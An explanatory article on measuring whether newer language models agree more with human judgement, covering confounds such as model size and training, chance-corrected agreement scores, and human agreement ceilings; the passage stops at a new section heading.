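# Do Newer Language Models Agree More with Human Judgement? Generation, Scale and Training as Confounds

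## What is being compared when a new model is said to agree more with people

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then produces new text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba release new models several times a year. Researchers test what these models can do, and they also test how closely the models' answers match people's, often on tasks where people's answers are the only standard. "Agreement" in these studies means a measured match between two sets of answers and does not imply that a model holds views.

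Several studies report that newer models agree with people more than older ones do. But a model from 2026 is also usually larger than one from 2024, is less often available to download, and was trained on different text by different methods. Most of these differences could raise or lower agreement, so a rise from one year to the next isn't enough to identify the cause.

### The human side of the comparison

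Studies commonly compare models with four kinds of human judgement. The first is readers' choices of what to highlight. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) uses sentences that people highlighted in web documents while reading for their own purposes. The second is labels or ratings from annotators, whom researchers ask to judge a text. *UDHRBench* (2026) uses them for human-rights violations in model answers, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses them for answers to open-ended questions. The third is moral choices from the Moral Machine, an experiment that gathered 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) gave language models the same kind of dilemma. The fourth is responses in psychology experiments. Binz,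 Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection of these, from 208,021 participants, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*.

The references also differ in whether they represent people in aggregate or individually. Takemoto compares each model with one aggregate profile of human preferences, while Binz and colleagues score how well a model predicts each participant's individual responses. A model could move closer to the average person without getting better at predicting a particular one. So greater agreement with one kind of reference is weak evidence of greater agreement with another.

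### What changes from one model to the next

A study's panel is the set of models it compares, and an arm is one of those models together with its settings. To look for a trend, researchers sort the arms into generations. Nakayashiki and Watanabe sort by year of release, from 2024 to 2026, across eleven vendors. Binz and colleagues follow the version numbers of a single line, Alibaba's Qwen, from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, uses a finer division, comparing dated versions that OpenAI had released under the same name. Sorting by year mixes vendors, so a change in which companies are in the group can look like a change over time. Following one line avoids this but provides little evidence about other companies' models.

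Scale means the size of a model, usually measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models in Takemoto's panel range from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. Scale can also mean the amount of computation used in training. Vendors of closed models mostly keep both figures secret. Takemoto used published estimates for these models, whereas bin Ahmad and Takemoto had limited their analysis of size to models with known parameter counts. Scale can also be described by a rough tier, such as "small" or "frontier" (the most capable models of the day).

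A newer model is not always larger. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and its Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. A drop in agreement from version 3.1 to 3.2 would be very weak evidence about Meta's progress, because the newer models are also smaller.

A model's training regime is what its developer trained it on and in which stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the usual order. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow instructions. Post-training then adapts the base model to a use, most often as an assistant. The developer may train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), reward answers that human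 raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or reward correct answers where a computer can check them, as in mathematics. This last method helps produce "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Most panels consist of post-trained models. Takemoto prioritized them because base models often respond unreliably to a conversational prompt. The choice is sensible, but it means that a trend across such a panel combines the effects of changes in pretraining and post-training.

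Vendors change several of these things in one release because they are selling a product and have no reason to run a controlled experiment. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) traces such changes through OpenAI's GPT line. GPT-3 was a text predictor with 175 billion parameters that could take in about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. GPT-3.5 added tuning for chat, GPT-4 accepted images, GPT-4o added speech, and GPT-4.1 could take in about a million tokens and had stronger support for outside tools. GPT-5 launched as a system in which a router sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-5 therefore means comparing a single model with a system of several, and OpenAI published much less about how it built GPT-5.

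Cost also discourages developers from changing one thing at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the price of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and notes that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. A developer with three ways to improve a model will normally use all three. Building a second model that differs in only one respect would be expensive, and would mainly help outsiders see what that one change did.

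Distillation makes even a model's size harder to interpret. A developer distils a model by training a small "student" on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A small model from 2026 may therefore have learned some of its behaviour from a much larger one, and its parameter count will not reflect this.

### Open weights are a form of access

A model's parameters are also called its weights. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed if users can reach it only through the vendor's service. This difference, called the weight regime, is about access. Publishing the weights doesn't change them, so a model run in the same way would give the same answers before and after they became public.

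Studies still split their panels into open and closed models, and the two groups often get different results, probably because they also differ in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are somewhat less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a closed group will tend to contain more capable models. The groups may also differ in training data and post-training, but outsiders can seldom check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose, and found training data and training computation among the most opaque topics.

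Open weights do not solve this problem, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. In the index, IBM and AI21 Labs, which both release open models, average 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, average 30. When closed models agree more with people than open ones do, the cause is probably some difference in size or training that nobody outside the companies can see.

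Whether a model's weights are open affects what researchers can measure. A vendor's service may add filters, or a router like the one in GPT-5, so the answers may reflect more than the model. Some measurements also need more than the model's answers. Binz and colleagues scored each model by the probability it assigned to the response a participant had given, which anyone can compute from downloaded weights. The three model families at the centre of their study are all open. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is possible only if the developer has released both.

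### Confounders and mediators

Suppose a survey finds that people who exercise more are healthier. Obesity could be involved in two different ways, and Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* to show how hard it can be to tell them apart.

Perhaps some people were already obese, and obesity both kept them from exercising and damaged their health. The people who exercise are then also less likely to be obese, so part of what looks like the benefit of exercise is really the harm of obesity. This is called confounding, and obesity is the confounder. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* (D'Arrigo, Abd El Hafeez and colleagues, 2024) defines a confounder as a variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome, but not on the causal path between them.

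Or perhaps exercise reduces obesity, which makes people healthier. Obesity is then a mediator, a step on the causal path from exercise to health.

The analyst should compare people who are equally obese if obesity is a confounder, but not if it is a mediator, because the comparison would then remove part of the benefit the analyst set out to measure. *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* examines how large the resulting bias can be. A survey that recorded obesity only once can't show which case applies, because the correlations may look the same in both. D'Arrigo and colleagues say the decision depends on knowing the mechanism. Inoue and colleagues pass on the advice to report the result both with and without the adjustment when the order of events is unclear.

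In a comparison of newer and older language models, generation is the possible cause, agreement with people is the outcome, and model size is the most obvious possible confounder.

### Three questions in one sentence

"Do newer models agree more with people?" can mean any of the following:

1. Do the models on offer today agree with people more than the models on offer two years ago did?
2. Does a later model agree more than an earlier one of equal size and training?
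3. If agreement rose, which change raised it?

A publisher that wants software to pick out the sentences its readers would pick is comparing the available models as they are, so it has no reason to correct for size. If the newer model agrees more with readers because it is larger, the publisher still benefits.

This question does require a panel of models that resembles the market. In an invented example, small models match people on 60% of items and large ones on 70%, in both 2024 and 2026. A researcher tests four small models and one large one from 2024, then one small and four large from 2026. Average agreement rises from 62% to 68%, even though agreement at each size is unchanged. If the two groups reflect what people were using in each year, users gained six points. If the researcher chose whichever models were cheap or convenient to run, the six-point rise reflects only that choice.

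That zero answers the like-for-like question, for which size is a confounder. Comparing models of similar size would address this, but the necessary models may not exist. The base model that best predicted human responses in the study by Binz and colleagues has 72 billion parameters and belongs to the Qwen2.5 generation. Alibaba has released no base models in the larger sizes for its latest Qwen generations.

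If two models had the same size, data, architecture and post-training, they would differ only in release date, which does not itself cause anything. Asking whether newer models agree more with people at equal size and training therefore makes sense only once the researcher says which features must be equal and which may differ. Takemoto, for instance, treats release date as a stand-in for improvements that do not depend on size, such as better training practice or better selection of data.

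The question of cause is the hardest, because size may be a mediator. If two more years of investment let vendors train larger models, and larger models agree more with people, then the gain came about through growth in size, and correcting for size would remove the gain we are trying to explain. But not all variation in size results from release date, since vendors also release small and large models within one generation.

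One of Takemoto's results bears on all three questions. Adding the release date to an analysis that included size did not improve the prediction of agreement (p = 0.76). On the like-for-like question, this means Takemoto did not detect any gain at equal size. It does not show that the models on offer have stopped improving. On the cause, Takemoto suggests that gains over time may be "largely mediated" by growth in size. That is plausible, but it needs evidence that agreement rose with date when size was left out of the analysis, and every regression in Takemoto's comparison includes size. The models also cover a short period, with 95% dating from 2024 or 2025.

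The changes in a release can also push in different directions. Binz and colleagues found that Qwen's base models matched human behaviour more closely from one generation to the next, while post-training reduced that match by a growing amount. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that between Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, Sonnet moved closer to human moral preferences and Haiku moved further away.

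## Scoring agreement beyond chance

All three questions require measuring agreement, and some agreement happens by chance. If two people each underline a fifth of an article's sentences at random, about a fifth of each person's choices will match the other's. They will share more if both tend to underline sentences near the beginning. A score that isn't corrected for this can rise just because a new model selects more sentences from the opening paragraphs.

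Correcting for chance agreement is harder than it seems. Nakayashiki and Watanabe got the correction wrong twice before settling on their current method, and they published both mistakes.

### The reader-highlight study

Nakayashiki and Watanabe work at Glasp, the company that runs the social highlighting platform their data come from. Nobody pays the platform's users to highlight or tells them what to look for. The study covers 120 documents from 78 domains and 2,523 mark sets, each consisting of everything one reader highlighted in one document. The data have no user identifiers, so the number of distinct readers is unknown.

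The platform can show other readers' highlights on the page, which would make readers look more alike if they copied each other. The feature is off by default, and the authors assume few people turn it on, but they can't verify this from their data. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since readers' highlights are probably worth more if a model can't reproduce them. In the study's favour, the authors fixed their main tests before running any model in the panel, and they released the marks as sentence numbers so others can check the scores.

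The panel has 18 arms from 11 vendors, ranging from 8-billion-parameter models to frontier models. Each model received an identical prompt and a whole document as a list of numbered sentences, then ranked every sentence by importance. The top fifth of the ranking counts as the model's selection.

### Excess agreement, step by step

The score compares two selections from the same document. They can come from two readers, two models, or a reader and a model.

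1. Set a budget *b*, equal to a fifth of the document's sentences. For a document of 70 sentences, *b* is 14.
2. Cut both selections to exactly *b* sentences. A model's selection is its top *b*. Readers supply no ranking, so the authors draw *b* of a reader's marks at random and leave out readers who marked fewer.
3. Count the sentences that the two selections share.
4. Estimate how many they would share if only position and length mattered. To do this, swap each chosen sentence at random for one from its "band", meaning sentences of similar length in the same part of the document. A substitute must lie within 0.10 of the original in relative depth (about seven sentences either way in a document of 70) and within 0.10 in its rank by length. The original itself also counts as a possible draw.
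5. Subtract this expected overlap from the real one, and divide by *b*.

As a formula, with A and B for the two selections, A′ and B′ for their resampled versions, and E for the average over many resamplings:

excess(A, B) = (|A ∩ B| − E|A′ ∩ B′|) / b

The median document has 70 sentences, so each reader or model names 14. Two readers share 4.1 of them. Position and length alone predict about 3.5, which leaves 0.6 beyond chance. The paper's main example of a model pair, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, shares 8.7 sentences. Position and length predict 5.9 of these, which leaves 2.8 beyond chance. Dividing by 14 gives an excess agreement of about 0.04 for the readers and 0.20 for the models.

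The correction subtracts much more from the models' overlap than from the readers'. Purely random selections would overlap by 20%, but the expected overlap is 25% for two readers and 42% for the two models, because the models' choices are concentrated in similar places. The raw overlaps, 29% for the readers and 62% for the models, mostly reflect sentence position and length.

### Two corrections that failed

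The first version of the correction overestimated chance agreement. A nearby sentence can often replace any of several chosen ones, and this version added up its chances of replacing each. If a sentence has a one-in-two chance of replacing each of two chosen sentences, adding gives a probability of 1, but the chance that it appears in the resampled set is 0.75. The error was 0.98 sentences for a pair of models and 0.41 for a pair of readers, which is large beside the 2.8 and 0.6 sentences the study is meant to measure. The error lowered every excess figure, and did so most for arms whose choices cluster in one part of the document.

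The next version underestimated the overlap expected by chance. It replaced each sentence independently, so two chosen sentences could land on the same substitute, which shrank the resampled set. The set shrank to 79% of its proper size for a method that keeps the first fifth of a document, to 91 or 92% for the two models, and to 93% for readers. Smaller sets overlap less, so the excess over chance came out too high, especially for clustered selections.

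A random baseline exposed this fault. A program that picks sentences at random agrees with other methods only by chance, so its excess agreement with any of them should be about zero. But its excess agreement with the method that keeps the first fifth was well above zero. The current version never draws the same substitute twice, which keeps the set at full size. Excess agreement is now within 0.006 of zero for all six pairs that include the random baseline.

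This check prevented a false finding. Under the faulty version, two pairs of classical summarising methods (older programs that pick sentences by rules such as word frequency) appeared to agree more than two readers do, which would have suggested that any two algorithms agree more than people. The same kind of fault could create a false trend across generations if newer models cluster their choices more or less than older ones.

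The correction also accounts for models that fail the task. Nine of the 18 arms returned the sentences in their original order on at least one document, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 22% of the documents it completed. Readers tend to mark early sentences, so returning the original order would earn credit under raw overlap, but its excess agreement is near zero.

### The width of the band

The analyst has to choose how far away a substitute may lie. Nakayashiki and Watanabe tried three tolerances:

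| Tolerance | Sentences in the median band | Sentences with no substitute | Two readers | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 27.5% | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 (used in the study) | 7 | 4.3% | 0.040 | 0.203 |
| 0.20 | 22 | 0.2% | 0.064 | 0.317 |

With a narrow band, more than a quarter of sentences have nothing to swap with. These sentences add equally to the real and the expected overlap, so they contribute nothing to the score. With a wide band, a swap can move a sentence far from its original place, so the correction removes less of the effect of position.

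The scores roughly quadruple from the narrowest tolerance band to the widest, but the models' score stays at about five times the readers', so comparisons within the study are fairly safe. A score such as 0.04 means little unless the tolerance is also given, and it should not be compared with a score from a study that used a different tolerance.

### How the control and the prompt affect the result

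*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026), a companion paper on the same 120 documents, measured how often controls of this kind raise false alarms. The paper uses a different score, which compares how often a model keeps sentences that many readers marked with how often it keeps unmarked sentences of similar position and length.

The method was tested on artificial selections generated from position and length alone, so the true effect was zero. Controlling for depth alone, by comparing sentences within the same tenth of a document, still produced false alarms in 20 to 36% of cases, compared with an intended rate of 2.5%. Depth alone isn't enough because people also tend to mark longer sentences. Matching on both depth and length cut the false alarms to between 4.5 and 7%, still about two to three times the intended rate.

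The wording of the task also had a large effect. When the prompt asked GPT-5.4 to rank sentences by importance for compressing the document, its advantage on reader-marked sentences was 0.158. The advantage fell to 0.074 when the prompt asked which sentences a typical reader would highlight, even though that prompt describes the actual target.

Position affected this comparison even though the documents were the same, because the two prompts led the model to choose from different depths. The first analysis did not control for position because it was assumed not to matter when the documents were identical. Adding this control reduced the ratio between the prompts from 2.5 to 2.1.

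A factor of two is large enough to hide or imitate a difference between generations. The 18-arm panel avoids the most obvious form of this problem by giving every arm the same prompt. With only one prompt, though, it can't rule out that the wording suits newer models better than older ones.

### Kappa and the frequency of labels

Many studies ask people and models for labels instead of selections. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for how often each rater uses each label:

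κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels independently. The score is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

In an invented example, a person and a model each check 100 answers for harmful content and agree on 84. If both call 90 answers harmless and 10 harmful, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If both instead split the answers 50 to 50 and still agree on 84, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.68.

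*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 models from 2024 to 2026. On MT-Bench, where experts say which of two chatbot answers they prefer, the models matched the experts on 79 to 85% of items, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance doesn't explain the whole gap, because the raw figure leaves out items that the experts called a tie.

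The choice between these scores can change which model looks better. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, matched people on 84.3% of items, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, matched them on 83.6%. But GPT-5.4 has the higher kappa, at 0.457 compared with 0.440 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both differences are small, but people often infer progress from small differences.

Kappa would not have corrected for sentence position and length in the highlights, because its chance level depends only on how many sentences each party picks. For both pairs, the overlap expected by chance would be 20%. At the overlaps above, kappa would be about 0.12 for the two readers and 0.53 for the two models, and slightly more than half of each figure would come from position and length.

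Kappa has one advantage over excess agreement because it always gives identical selections a score of 1. Excess agreement divides by the budget, so its maximum depends on the overlap expected by chance. When that overlap is 42%, the maximum is 0.58. Dividing by this maximum would put the two models at 0.35 and the two readers at 0.05, so the models would score between six and seven times as high as the readers instead of five times.

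Researchers often use correlation to measure agreement between grades on a scale. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics side by side because each misses something. If a model marks every exam two points lower than a human examiner, the correlation is perfect, although the model may fail students the examiner would pass. The average absolute error shows the two-point difference, and kappa on the pass-or-fail decision reflects any disagreement over who passes.

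### Distances and probabilities

To compare models with the aggregate human profile from the Moral Machine, Takemoto gave them up to 10,000 dilemmas and worked out nine numbers for each model, one for each factor, such as whether the characters are young or old, or people or pets. Each number is the average change in the probability of a choice when that factor changes and the others stay fixed. The score is the Euclidean distance between the model's nine numbers, *m*, and the human ones, *h*:

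D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

A lower distance means closer agreement, but the distance alone doesn't show how a model differs from humans. A model that decides by coin toss has a vector of nine zeros, so its distance is the length of the human vector, and a model that has every human preference at double strength is the same distance away.

Binz and colleagues take the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to each human response, then average these values over all responses. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.8 gives 0.22, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The score heavily penalizes a model that is confident and wrong, and it rewards a model that is uncertain where people differ.

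### When one change is both a gain and a loss

Suppose 70% of people in an experiment choose option A and 30% choose B. An older model gives A a probability of 70%, while a newer but otherwise identical model gives it 99%.

| Score | Older model | Newer model | Verdict on the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sampled answer matches a random person | 58% | 70% | better |
| Chance that the model's likeliest answer matches a random person | 70% | 70% | same |
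| Distance from the human share choosing A | 0 points | 29 points | worse |
| Average negative log-likelihood | 0.61 | 1.39 | worse |

The newer model scores even worse on log-likelihood than a coin toss, which would score 0.69. A study that sampled one answer per question would still report that the newer model agrees more with people.

This matters for real trends because post-training can make a model's answers more uniform. Binz and colleagues tested whether this alone explained why post-trained models predicted people less well than base models. If it did, a model's most likely answer would match people's choices just as often after post-training. They found that post-trained models were also less accurate in experiments with a fixed set of choices, so more uniform answers may explain part of the gap but not all of it.

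Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found a reversal similar to the one in the table. They compared models built on the same base, some trained for reasoning and others with human feedback. On items where annotators were most divided, the reasoning models estimated the division better in only 18% of comparisons. When the researchers sampled answers and scored them against the majority label, the reasoning models won 62.5% of the time. The way they collected answers also mattered, because when they asked for percentages, the reasoning models usually lost on the majority label as well.

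Other conflicts between studies are harder to attribute to the choice of score. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely models predict the share of a group that gives each answer. On its scale, 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than giving every answer an equal share. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 and the instruction-tuned version 27.6. Yet the same base model came first among all those tested by log-likelihood on individual responses.

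The scores differ, but so do the tasks. Hu and colleagues also read the base model's probabilities directly but asked the tuned model to state percentages. They had found that tuned models do much better when asked for percentages. A reader who saw only one of these studies could easily get the wrong general view of instruction tuning.

### How far the result depends on the task

Even when measured with the same score, agreement varies greatly from task to task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets of human judgements, and compared them with the judgements of 11 models, using kappa for categories and a rank correlation for graded ratings.

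GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in that study, reached a kappa of 0.84 when judging which answer follows an instruction better, but scored −0.24, which is worse than chance, on one set of safety judgements. Average kappa varied much less between models, from 0.10 to 0.28 among the six that gave valid answers most reliably.

The ranking of the models also changes with the task. In judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, the open model Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.55 and GPT-4o scored 0.34. On a set of instruction-following comparisons designed to mislead the judge, GPT-4o scored 0.58 and Mixtral-8x7B only 0.06. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date, but newer models could easily show the same pattern.

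Refusals make the safety results harder to interpret. When a model declined to answer or replied in the wrong form, Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random judgement, which tends to pull kappa towards zero. A newer model that refuses more often would therefore seem to agree with people less, even if its judgement on the questions it answers had not changed.

A change in training can also have opposite effects on different tasks. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on the correlation between predicted and actual human choices. In games that last several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 comparisons. In single-round games, the post-trained model had the higher correlation about four times as often as the base model,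 and in choices between lotteries about twice as often.

The same problem arises when comparing models from different years. On MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer experts preferred, Norman and colleagues found a kappa of 0.465 for Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, and 0.457 for GPT-5.4, released 15 months later. On JudgeBench (unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH), where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.283 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.606. GPT-5.4 was much better at recognising correct answers but no better at matching the experts' preferences.

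## How much agreement people leave room for

GPT-5.4 may have matched the experts' preferences no better than an older model because the experts disagree among themselves, and no single answer can match two people who want different things. To judge whether a kappa of 0.457 is close to the best possible score, we need to know how much people agree with each other on the same task by the same measure (the human yardstick) and the highest score a predictor could expect to reach (the ceiling). Without these numbers, we also can't tell whether a rise of 0.02 between generations is most of the improvement that was still possible or very little of it.

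### Why a model can beat the human yardstick

Suppose that on every question in a survey, 80% of people give one answer and 20% give the other. Two people picked at random will agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always gives the majority answer will match a random person on 80%. It scores 12 points higher than a second person would because it never gives the minority answer. The ceiling is 80% unless the model has information about the particular person.

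In an earlier version of the reader-highlight study, Nakayashiki and Watanabe mistakenly argued that a model could not agree with readers more than readers agree with each other. They later withdrew the argument and measured the upper limit on a model's agreement with readers instead.

Their method holds out one reader, combines the other readers' marks into a majority selection, and scores that selection against the held-out reader. This requires at least three readers with enough marks, which 71 of the 120 documents have. On those documents, excess agreement is +0.036 between two individual readers and +0.050 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.063) between the majority selection and the held-out reader.

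A consensus of two or three people is a rough estimate of what the crowd thinks, so adding readers should improve it. Only 15 documents had enough readers to test this. The score on these documents rose from +0.031 with two readers in the consensus to about +0.056 with six, then levelled off. Nakayashiki and Watanabe take +0.056 as the ceiling.

| Predictor of a reader's highlights | Excess agreement | Share of the ceiling |
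|---|---|---|
| Consensus of six other readers | +0.056 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 18 arms | +0.047 | 84% |
| One other reader | +0.036 | 64% |
| GPT-5.4, which the authors chose in advance | +0.032 | 58% |
| DeepSeek v3.1, the median arm | +0.021 | 37% |

These percentages are uncertain because the ceiling comes from 15 documents, while the models' scores come from many more. Using the +0.050 from the larger sample instead puts the three models at 94%, 64% and 42%. With either figure, the best model is close to the ceiling and the typical one is less than halfway there.

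The room for agreement is also small in absolute terms. In the median document, where each party names 14 sentences, perfect knowledge of the crowd's choices would add 0.8 of a sentence to the agreement that position and length predict. Gemini 3.1 Pro already adds about 0.7. A model given a particular reader's interests might agree more with that reader, but the models in this study had no information about the reader.

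How much a model can agree with people depends on the task and on the people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human annotators on coding tasks from 14 published papers. Agreement between models and humans closely tracked agreement among the humans, and both fell on the less reliable tasks. The study also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the original annotators less than the models did. Whether a model looks better than people or equal to them can therefore depend on whom the researcher recruits. A newer model can also look worse than an older one because its test included more questions on which people disagree.

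### The best of 18

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84% is probably too high, because it is the highest of 18 noisy scores. If 18 models all had a true score of +0.030, and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.005 (roughly the study's precision for a single model), the highest score would average about +0.039. That is 70% of the ceiling, while the true figure would be 54%. The real bias is likely to be smaller than in this example, because all 18 scores are based on the same documents and readers and so share some of the error.

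Comparing each generation's best model is a poor way to look for a trend, because a generation with more arms in the panel has more chances of a high score by luck.

GPT-5.4's 58% doesn't have this problem, because the authors singled the model out before seeing the panel's results. They also wrote down predictions for four OpenAI models released after the main analysis was finished, then ran them. These models scored between +0.029 and +0.042. None was detectably above the level of two readers, and none reached Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. This is decent evidence that the ceiling is real, although four models from one vendor can't rule out that some model will exceed it.

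### How a ceiling bends a trend

In the 80/20 survey, an early model might identify the majority answer on 60% of questions, and its successors on 80%, 90% and 95%. Each successor makes half as many mistakes as the model before it, but agreement with a random person rises from 56% to 68%, 74% and 77%. Because these gains shrink from 12 points to 6 and then 3, someone looking only at agreement would probably conclude that progress was stalling.

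Ratios cause the opposite problem when scores are close to zero. The weakest arm in the highlight study, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, has an excess agreement with readers of +0.006, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is almost eight times as high. In the median document, the difference between them is less than 0.6 of a sentence. The ratio is also very unstable. If Granite's true score were 0.005 higher, Gemini's would be about four times as high, and if it were 0.005 lower, 47 times. The difference would stay between 0.036 and 0.046. The study's averages for 2024 and 2026 models, +0.013 and +0.037, need the same caution, since they differ by a factor of 2.9 but only a third of a sentence.

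### Fifty-four judges near the human level

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges, which grade other models' answers. Three expert annotators and every judge scored the same 1,994 answers against a reference answer, with partial credit allowed. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801. The paper rates each judge by its average kappa with the three annotators.

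| Judge | Released | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 0.699 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 0.811 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 0.730 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.792 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 0.756 |
| GPT-5 chat | August 2025 | 0.720 |

Among models that score near the human level, the ranking does not follow release date. Llama 3 70B scores above GPT-4.1, which came out a year later, and above the still later gpt-oss-120b. The scores of Meta's 70-billion-parameter models decline gradually over three releases, while its 8-billion-parameter model, which had more room to improve, scored higher in version 3.1 than in version 3.

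A ceiling can explain why the 70B models' scores stopped rising, but it can't make scores fall. The steps from 0.811 to 0.798 and 0.786 are small enough to be mostly noise. GPT-5 chat's score of 0.720 probably isn't noise, and lack of room doesn't explain it because it is well below the human level. GPT-5 chat also isn't just stricter by a constant amount, because that wouldn't change its correlation with the annotators' average score, which is lower too (0.809, compared with 0.880 for Llama 3 70B).

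The ranking might have been different if newer models had written the answers. Han and colleagues generated them with models from the Llama 3.1 and Mixtral families, including Mixtral 8x22B, which was also the judge with the highest kappa (0.813). Judges may treat answers in a familiar style differently, which could raise or lower their agreement with people.

Han and colleagues call four of the top judges "super-consistent" because they agree with the annotators more than the annotators typically agree with each other. The researchers leave open whether such judges are more reliable or are missing nuances. The survey example suggests a more mundane explanation, that these judges sit near the middle of the annotators' opinions. The figure of 0.801 is a point of comparison, not the maximum possible agreement. Measuring that maximum would mean scoring the consensus of several annotators against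 another annotator, so it's unclear how much higher a judge at 0.813 could score.

### Treating readers and models alike

The human benchmark also depends on how a study trims people's answers. The highlight study keeps a model's top choices but removes a reader's marks at random until they fit the budget. The median reader marked 1.52 times the budget, so about a third of that reader's choices are discarded, which may include the sentences they cared about most.

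Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested how much this matters by applying the readers' procedure to the models. If a reader marked 21 sentences in a document with a budget of 14, the researchers took a model's top 21 sentences and drew 14 at random. Agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from +0.203 to +0.122. The gap between the two models' agreement and two readers' agreement halved, from +0.163 to +0.082.

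They then grouped pairs of readers by how far both had exceeded the budget, and trimmed the models to match:

| Marks made, as a multiple of the budget | Reader pairs | Two readers | Two models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1.25 | 123 | +0.054 | +0.204 | +0.150 |
| 1.25 to 1.75 | 146 | +0.048 | +0.098 | +0.049 |
| 1.75 to 2.50 | 90 | +0.024 | +0.066 | +0.042 |
| 2.50 and above | 50 | 0.000 | −0.003 | −0.002 |

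The models agree with each other more than the readers do in every row except the last, where the random draw discards so much that neither pair agrees beyond chance and the comparison is uninformative. The finding that models agree more therefore holds, but "five times as much" depends heavily on the procedure.

The figure of +0.036 from comparing two readers is probably too easy a target for judging whether new models have reached the human level. Comparing two readers involves two random draws, while comparing a model with a reader involves only one, and the extra draw lowers the figure for readers. That figure also leaves out most readers, because only 19.4% of the mark sets contain enough sentences to fill the budget.

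The generation at which models appear to reach human level can also depend on the scoring target, even when the documents are the same. In their companion paper, Nakayashiki and Watanabe scored predictors against the sentences that the crowd marked most often. On the 92 documents where this was possible, one reader scored +0.182, GPT-5.4 +0.184 and Claude Opus 5 +0.230. GPT-5.4 is level with a person on this target but slightly below one when the task is to match individual readers, though neither difference is larger than the noise.

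### Documents that changed after people read them

So far the human side has been a fixed target. If it moves, agreement can rise or fall while the models stay the same.

Readers marked the documents in the highlight study over about seven years, but every model read a copy from 2026. If a page changed in between, some readers marked text that no longer exists. Nakayashiki and Watanabe reasoned that this should lower agreement between readers most where the marks are spread over a long time, because those readers may have seen different versions. They split the documents at the median spread of 38 months. Agreement between readers was +0.035 on the documents with the shorter spread and +0.046 on those with the longer one, the opposite of what changing pages would produce. Agreement between models was also higher on the documents with the longer spread, at +0.218 compared with +0.189, which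 suggests that the two groups of documents differ in some other way.

The test would miss a page that changed once, after all its readers had marked it. The readers would still agree with each other, but the models would have read a different text. That would lower every model's agreement with readers, but it wouldn't obviously favour newer models, since all the models read the same copy.

### People who disagree with themselves

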